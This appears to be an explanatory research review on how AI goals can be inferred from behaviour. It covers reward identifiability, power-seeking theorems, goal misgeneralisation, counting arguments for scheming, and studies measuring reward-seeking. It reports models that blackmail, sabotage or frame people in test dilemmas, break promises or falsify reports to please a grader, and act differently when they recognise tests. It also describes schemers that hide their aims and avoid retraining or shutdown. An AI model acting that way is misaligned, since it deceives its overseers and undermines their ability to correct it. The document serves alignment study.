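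The situations that matter most for an AI system may be ones nobody can stage convincingly, such as a real chance to disable its monitoring. The proof also takes the list of states as given. If the states don't include whether anyone is watching, the recovered reward can't depend on that.

Amin and Singh also assume that the agent behaves optimally for some reward. Any behaviour is optimal for a constant reward, so no number of experiments can rule out that the agent has no preferences.

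### Different rewards, same behaviour

Within a single environment, even an agent's complete policy is compatible with many rewards. Andrew Ng and others showed in 1999 that one can change a reward R as follows without changing which policies are optimal:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here action a leads from state s to state s′. Φ can assign any number to a state, except that states where the task ends get zero. The *discount factor* γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, relative to the same reward now. This change is called *potential shaping*.

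Suppose a warehouse robot has three states: start, shelf and exit. From the start it can go to the shelf, where it picks up a parcel, or straight to the exit. At the shelf it can wait or leave. The reward R is 10 for leaving with a parcel and 4 for leaving without one. Shaping with γ = 0.9, Φ(start) = 2, Φ(shelf) = 10 and Φ(exit) = 0 turns R into R′. The last column shows another reward, R″, which differs from R′ only in its value for waiting.

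| Move | R | R′ | R″ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to shelf | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Start to exit | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Shelf to exit | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait one step at shelf | 0 | −1 | −0.1 |

With R, fetching the parcel is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and leaving at once is worth 4. With R′, they are worth 7 and 2. Along every route, the terms that shaping adds cancel except for −Φ(start), so each option loses the same 2 points. R looks like a goal of delivering parcels and R′ like a goal of reaching the shelf, but the robot does the same thing with R, R′ and R″.

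Now suppose the door between the shelf and the exit jams, so that a robot at the shelf has to wait forever. With R, going to the shelf is worth 0 and leaving at once is still worth 4. With R′, the endless waiting subtracts 9, so going to the shelf is worth 7 − 9 = −2, compared with 2 for leaving. The robots with R and R′ both leave at once. With R″, the waiting subtracts only 0.9, so going to the shelf is worth 6.1, and the robot goes there and stays.

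The ambiguity between R and R′ is harmless because shaping preserves the best behaviour however the environment changes, as long as the discount factor stays the same. The ambiguity between R and R″ matters for safety because the two produce the same behaviour until the door jams.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which rewards remain possible given different kinds of evidence. Knowing all the optimal actions in the original warehouse does not distinguish R from R″. An agent that sometimes makes mistakes can be more informative, if it makes a mistake less often when that mistake loses more reward. In a standard model of such an agent, with one particular level of noise, the robot at the shelf would wait 27% of the time with R or R′ and 48% of the time with R″.

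Even this evidence leaves some dangerous ambiguity when an action has uncertain results. Suppose a lever turns on a red or a green light with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either light has the same average as a reward of 3 for red and −1 for green. If someone rewires the lever so that red comes on 90% of the time, the averages become 1 and 2.6. More extreme rewards for the two lights can keep the original average at 1 and produce any average after the rewiring. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward can fit the training environment perfectly and still be essentially unconstrained wherever the transition probabilities change. Their proof requires rewards that depend on an action's result as well as on the state and the action.

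States that an optimal agent never visits are another source of ambiguity. Their rewards can be almost anything, as long as they don't make those states worth visiting. These ambiguities don't matter for predicting what the agent will do where it was optimal before, since all the remaining rewards imply the same behaviour there.

### Splitting behaviour into planner and reward

These methods for inferring a reward assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants, or that its mistakes follow a known pattern. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward into a policy:

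$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any reward and any policy, some planner maps the reward to the policy, even if it does so by ignoring the reward and always producing that policy. A strong chess program's moves could be explained by a goal of winning pursued well or a goal of losing pursued terribly. In general, if a planner p and a reward R fit an agent's behaviour, so do −p and −R, where −p does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Both pairs predict the same move in every position, so watching the program in more environments cannot distinguish them.

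Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem either, because two minus signs add very little to a description. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as that the agent values nothing and just follows its policy, or that it gets a point for every action it takes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue less formally that any reasonable account of a person's values and biases is more complicated than these. Choosing the reasonable account requires what they call "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational.

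Getting the sign of a goal wrong could be disastrous in a machine that learns human values. The sign makes no difference to predicting a chess program's moves, unless someone improves the program's planner but keeps its goal. A program whose goal was to lose would then start losing.

The world-model theorem also assumes competence, but there the tester states the goals and can count how often the agent achieves them. Nobody can measure an agent's competence this way when its goal is unknown.

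### Coherence theorems

Researchers have often used coherence theorems to argue that capable agents must be competent at pursuing something. Suppose someone will pay a cent to swap a banana for an apple, a cherry for a banana, or an apple for a cherry. A trader can swap their apple for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple again, leaving them three cents poorer. An agent with consistent preferences avoids this. According to the argument, a capable AI system won't throw away resources, so it will be a utility maximiser and therefore have goals.

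Rohin Shah objected that any policy maximises some utility function. One such function gives 1 to whatever action the policy chooses after each history and 0 to every other action. Armstrong and Mindermann use the same construction when they reward an agent with a point for every action it happens to take. A robot that twitches endlessly maximises such a function, so the function's existence doesn't imply that the robot steers towards anything.

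Wentworth replied that this trick works only because it treats whole histories as outcomes. The theorems have more content if there is a resource, such as money or energy, that the agent wants only for what it can get with it. An agent that could have reached the same result with less of that resource in every possible case is then not maximising utility. Even bacteria have to use energy efficiently, so researchers could test these predictions on them. Shah agreed, but considered the resource an additional assumption that doesn't follow from intelligence alone. Wentworth also sees problems with the existing theorems. For example, an idealised market doesn't waste resources, yet it generally doesn't behave like a single utility maximiser.

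*There are no coherence theorems* argues that none of the usual theorems proves that agents who fail to maximise expected utility will pursue strategies that some available alternative beats. The best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, derives a utility function from axioms about preferences. Showing that breaking an axiom leaves an agent worse off requires a separate argument.

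*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) argues, in response to Shah, that a pressure towards coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. Training can exert such pressure. If a robot's reward depends on where it ends up, running in circles will earn it less. This is a good reason to expect training to favour agents that steer towards outcomes, but it depends on how the developers set the reward. The pressure towards coherence also doesn't determine whether the robot steers towards the dock or the north end.

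### What the remaining goals might share

Even if training leaves many goals possible, most of them might call for some of the same behaviour. A robot that is switched off can't take parcels to the dock or to the north end, so either goal gives it a reason to keep running. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general idea in 2012 as the *instrumental convergence* thesis. He argued that some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, help with a wide range of final goals, so many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. If the thesis is right, one can predict these aims without knowing an agent's final goal.

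Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose an agent can go left to a single final state, or right to a junction where it can choose between two others. It stays forever in the final state it reaches and cares only about the reward there. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the final states. The 3 is on the right in four of them, so going right is best in two thirds of the cases.

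They define a state's power as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

V* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from state s, and subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being there. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. If rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the final state on the left has a power of 1/2 and the junction has a power of 2/3.

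The general proof also swaps states. If the options on the right include a copy of those on the left, swapping the rewards of matching states turns any reward function that favours left into one that favours right. Shutdown often resembles the single state on the left. If it is one of 100 final states and the agent can reach any of the others by staying on, avoiding shutdown is best for 99% of the ways to assign 100 different rewards.

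However, this percentage is not the probability that a trained network will avoid shutdown. Developers don't assign rewards at random, and training need not produce each possible goal equally often. The measure of power also depends on which reward functions are averaged. If they all reward only being shut down, shutdown has the most power. The theorem also assumes that rewards depend on states. If goals can concern whole histories of actions, as in Shah's construction, a utility function can favour twitching as easily as anything else, and the tendency to keep options open can disappear.

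Turner and colleagues proved their result for optimal policies and left learned ones to future work. In a later exchange, a critic compared reasoning from optimal policies to predicting what people do from the best possible brain for reproduction, which would contain vast knowledge at birth. Turner eventually accepted the criticism and said that not listening to it had been a serious error. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan with a utility function they represent internally. But that assumes an internal goal and a planner, which the theorems don't establish.

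A later extension by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli doesn't require optimality. It relies on *retargetability*, which is how easily a change in settings redirects a decision procedure from one outcome to another. In the example with three final states, if equally many settings lead to each state, two thirds of the settings send the agent right, even if it plans badly. The extension covers agents that settle for a good enough result and some agents trained by reinforcement learning. To apply it to a particular network, one would have to show that changes to the network's training could redirect the network towards the various outcomes about equally easily.

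In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad questions how much these theorems support the claim that AI may soon pose an existential risk. An agent that prefers a junction with two exits to a dead end is keeping an option open, which is very different from taking control away from people. To predict that an agent would take control, one would also need to know what it could do and what resistance it would face.

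In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner considers it implausible that scaling up networks with ordinary pretraining and a little training on human feedback would produce a schemer, an AI system that hides its aims to pursue them later. He explicitly excludes from this claim systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. A commenter asked about networks trained for a very long time on outcomes in many different environments. Developers already train models on whether they complete tasks, which gives those models more reason to steer towards outcomes and to acquire whatever helps achieve them. Such a model might seek access and resources only when a task calls for them, or it might seek them for a goal of its own.

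## Predicting goals from training success

A good training score shows that a network's goal, whatever it is, led to rewarded behaviour in training, but many goals could have done that. To predict which one the network has, researchers have counted the possible goals, worked out which motivations training would reinforce, and tested what particular kinds of training do to a model.

### Running past the coin

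In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is the only thing worth points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on a wide variety of computer-generated levels, always with the coin against the wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

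This is goal misgeneralisation. The agent acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward, apparently because it is pursuing something else. An agent that died or got stuck would show a failure of capability instead.

The behaviour was consistent across random seeds, much as all of McCoy's BERT runs failed on passive sentences. Many goals fitted the training levels, yet training kept producing agents that acted as if they had the same goal. That goal might have been to reach a tall, left-facing wall, but further experiments better supported "move right".

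Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. An agent that ignored the coin in those levels but otherwise played perfectly would lose at most 2% of the available reward, so a small difference in reward was enough to change what the agents pursued. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level. The resulting agents found coins anywhere in a level, including places where none had appeared during training.

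A little variety in training isn't always enough to teach the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. When they spread the cheese over a region around the corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

In another maze, the researchers trained the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line. When they then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well in training, so the preference for colour must have come from something about the network or the training algorithm rather than from the reward.

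### Counting the possible goals

Some researchers fear that training will produce schemers. Evan Hubinger and others introduced the modern form of this idea in 2019, and both Hubinger and Joe Carlsmith have set out counting arguments for it. The version in Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* runs roughly as follows:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward.
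2. A schemer can earn high reward with almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training helps it survive to pursue that goal.
3. So more of the goals compatible with high reward belong to schemers.
4. Other things equal, training is therefore more likely to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith finds a looser version more convincing. On this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* includes a similar condition when it gives the general form of such arguments: if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Most of the dispute is about whether there is such a reason.

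*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, 2024) shows that the same reasoning can lead to a false conclusion. It considers a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are about 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. If every function that fits the examples were equally likely, the network would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting a new problem right. But networks trained on this task do learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

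Tom Goldstein and others searched for networks that fit the training examples but fail elsewhere. They found some with near-perfect training accuracy that did little better than chance on new data. Many were close, in weight space, to the network that ordinary training produced, which was 98.5% accurate on new data. So training evidently isn't a random choice among all the networks that fit the examples.

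Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every possibility unless there is a reason to favour some. The result depends on how one divides the possibilities. *What goals will AIs have?*, for instance, groups possible goals into a short list of hypotheses, including a distorted version of the intended goals, reward itself, and proxies that correlated with reward in training. Assigning equal probability to each hypothesis gives a very different forecast from assigning equal probability to each individual goal.

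One reply to the addition example is that overfitting used to be a real problem, and it was reasonable to expect it until researchers developed methods that avoid it. Nobody has yet shown that current methods avoid scheming. Overfitting is also easier for developers to notice, because a network that has only memorised its training examples does badly when tested on new ones from the same source, while a schemer would do well on that test.

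Others accepted the criticism of Carlsmith's stricter argument and called the looser one weak evidence. They seem right to me about the counting itself, but that doesn't support Belrose and Pope's further claim that little reason to worry remains. If we reject equal weights for all goals, we still don't know the correct weights, which could favour schemers or count against them.

The missing weights can be written into the calculation. Let w(G) be how likely training is to produce an agent with goal G, before one takes the agent's behaviour into account. For any two goals,

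$$\frac{P(G_1 \mid \text{behaviour})}{P(G_2 \mid \text{behaviour})} = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid G_1)}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid G_2)} \times \frac{w(G_1)}{w(G_2)}$$

If both goals lead to the same behaviour in training, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the training record does not change the odds. Suppose one intended goal and 99 unintended ones all fit the record. If all 100 have equal weight, the intended goal has a probability of 1%. If training is 99 times as likely to produce it as any one of the others, its probability is 50%. Equal-score multiplicity gives the number of unintended goals but not the weights.

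Simplicity is one candidate basis for the weights, since networks may learn simple goals more readily. But Belrose and Pope point out that "simple" is ambiguous, and that under one common definition it means little more than "likely". The other main candidate is the path that training takes, because what a network learns early affects what it tries later. The agent that preferred yellow gems shows that such weights can be strong even when no known theory predicts them.

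Belrose and Pope also doubt that there are separate goals to count. Counting goals makes most sense if a network has a "goal slot" whose contents could be changed without changing the rest of the network. They expect networks to learn collections of context-dependent habits instead, because keeping abilities ready for every possible goal is inefficient. On their view, a goal is a way of describing behaviour, and training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. CoinRun remains a problem for this view, because its agents behaved well until researchers moved the coin.

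### Ranking motivations by what they cause

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025), starts from the consequences of each motivation. A motivation for X is a computation in the AI that favours actions it predicts will lead to X. Training reinforces a motivation to the extent that the resulting actions increase its influence over the AI's later behaviour.

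Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from another model. In their causal graph, the agent's actions affect the tests and the score, which determine the reward. The reward determines which motivations have influence once the model is in use, and that influence has long-term effects on the world. To estimate how strongly training reinforces a motivation for X, one finds X on the graph and asks whether pursuing it would increase the motivation's influence.

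Suppose 5 of 100 tests reject correct code. An agent that aims only to write correct code passes 95, while an agent that aims for reward passes all 100. Training therefore favours the second agent, although the developers wanted the first. Which agent training favours can also depend on what the agents are able to do. An agent that aims for a high reward figure in the log files will try to pass the tests if that is the only way to raise the figure. If it can edit the files without changing the reward used in training, it can raise the figure that way, but the edit earns it no reward in training.

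Several kinds of motivation tie for first when ranked by training success. *Fitness-seekers* pursue reward, their own influence or something closely tied to it. *Schemers* pursue a long-term consequence of having influence, such as more paperclips. *Kludges* are mixtures of narrower motivations that together produce the most highly rewarded behaviour. If the reward matched the developers' intentions perfectly, the intended motivations would also tie.

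The model can't distinguish these groups by their behaviour in training, but they may act differently elsewhere. Mallen and Shlegeris describe "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer an AI high reward for harmful behaviour.

| Motivation | In training | In an honest test | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Earns the maximum | Takes the offer | Probably acts as if still in training |
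| Its own influence | Earns the maximum | Declines, to avoid being retrained | Tries to remain in use |
| A long-term aim | Earns the maximum | Probably declines | Seeks long-term power |
| A mixture of narrow motivations | Earns the maximum | Depends on the mixture | Depends on the mixture |

A test that makes an honest offer can expose a reward-seeker, but a developer who discards every model that takes the offer may keep the schemers. A schemer may also give itself away if it mistakes a test for a real opportunity to act against its developers, and training can then remove it.

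To choose among the groups, Mallen and Shlegeris add implicit priors, which correspond to w in the formula above. One prior favours schemers, because there are many possible long-term aims. Speed counts against them, because a model can pursue reward directly without reasoning about how reward serves a distant aim. Current models also stay close to what they learned from human text, and often don't try cheating that would have earned more reward. Mallen and Shlegeris don't put numbers on these priors, so their model organises the competing arguments but doesn't settle them.

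The ranking is a prediction about the policy, since "motivation" doesn't imply a separate component inside the network. As with Shah's utility functions, one can describe any behaviour as a collection of motivations to do exactly what the model does in each context. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the original left out how a model's motivations might change when it reflects on them.

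### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training. Whenever the grader rewards the behaviour that developers intend, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what the models believed.

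They started with four versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that trained capabilities but included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained the copies on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one way of building a list in Python and users who prefer another. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. If each copy codes in the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

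An earlier design, which described only one party's preference, had failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership would endorse EU law, and adopted the style. The new design removes this ambiguity by putting two parties' preferences in conflict. To check it, the team trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, though the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

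Højmark and colleagues repeated the o3 experiment with three features of coding style and every pairing of grader, users, leadership and EU law, using 36 copies of each saved version. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

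They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completing the task | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model could falsify a report.

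These results are better evidence about the late version's motivations than its training score is, because they come from a situation in which reward and the developers' wishes conflict. In the terms of the behavioural selection model, they are evidence against the hypothesis that the late version simply does what its developers intend. They don't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from a schemer that pursues it to avoid modification, and Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both.

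In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell why the results differ. But this is at least a reason not to predict that a model will seek reward just because it did well in reinforcement learning.

### How traits spread without being rewarded

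Training can make a trait more common even if the reward never depends on it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form,

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f, z)}{\bar f}$$

where z is 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for one without it, and f is the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. The left side is the change in how common the trait is.

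Suppose half of a model's programs contain comments, and 60% of those pass their tests, compared with 40% of the others. If a training step multiplies the probability of each passing program by 1.2 and of each failing one by 0.8, the share with comments rises from 50% to 52%, even though the tests don't check for comments. In the paper's toy experiment, a trait likewise increased when the researchers made it correlate with the quality that earned reward, and decreased when they reversed the correlation. A trait that no answer displays can't spread, however useful it would be.

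Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and others, introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Variety in the training tasks may create one such pressure. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more variety makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and with enough variety it comes to dominate even if it is very rare at the start.

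A simple count shows why this might happen. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 episodes, split evenly among the kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind could help in 100 episodes if there are 10 kinds, but in only one episode if there are 1,000. Reasoning about what the grader wants could help in all 1,000 episodes in either case.

This complicates the lesson of CoinRun, where varied levels helped agents learn the intended goal. Moving the coin penalised agents that ran right, but no change to the levels could have penalised an agent for pursuing reward itself. Variety removes goals that lead to less reward in some training situations. This can include the intended goal if the reward doesn't always track it, but not reward-seeking. The CoinRun agents presumably had no concept of a grader to satisfy, but a language model can have one.

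### Training that carries over

The content of training can matter more than success on it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's model Claude could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases on average. The researchers then gave it different kinds of further training.

| Further training | Amount of text, in tokens | Harmful choices |
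|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two models scored about the same on the dilemmas, but the one trained on advice did better on a broader audit of misbehaviour. This is another case of equal-score multiplicity, and here the training data was a clue to which model would do better elsewhere. The clue is subtle, since the rate of harmful choices went back up to 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude revised the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

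In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of them targeted blackmail. In another experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why these methods work and caution that their tests could miss situations where a model would still do harm.

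Other evidence suggests that good behaviour can stay limited to particular contexts. Claude Sonnet 4 made harmful choices more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas similar to those in the test. Its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. These findings are compatible with the results on advice, which show that some training carries over, but they mean that developers have to check how far it does.

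### New situations and internal evidence

A new situation helps identify a model's goal when the candidate goals call for different actions in it, as they did when the coin was moved. But a capable model can recognise that it is being tested, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues found models that recognised a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user because they expected the evaluators to reward that. Partly for this reason, the team trained the beliefs into the models instead of stating them in a prompt.

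Examining a model's internals can help when its behaviour is ambiguous. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic in which a monitor that reads activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even though grading appeared in neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing an internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. These effects provide evidence that a high score alone could not, namely that the model used the representation.

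Identifying an apparent goal is not enough to predict behaviour. The CoinRun agents had one component that chose actions and another that estimated future reward, and Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different proxies. Someone who examined only the second might have named the wrong goal. Belrose and Pope give the example of a hospital system that generates surgical plans with a language model and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. The system's internal objective is to avoid lawsuits, but they expect that searching through more plans would turn up ones that exploit the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the operating room forever instead of operating. Predicting this would require knowing the objective, what the classifier responds to, and which plans the language model tends to generate.
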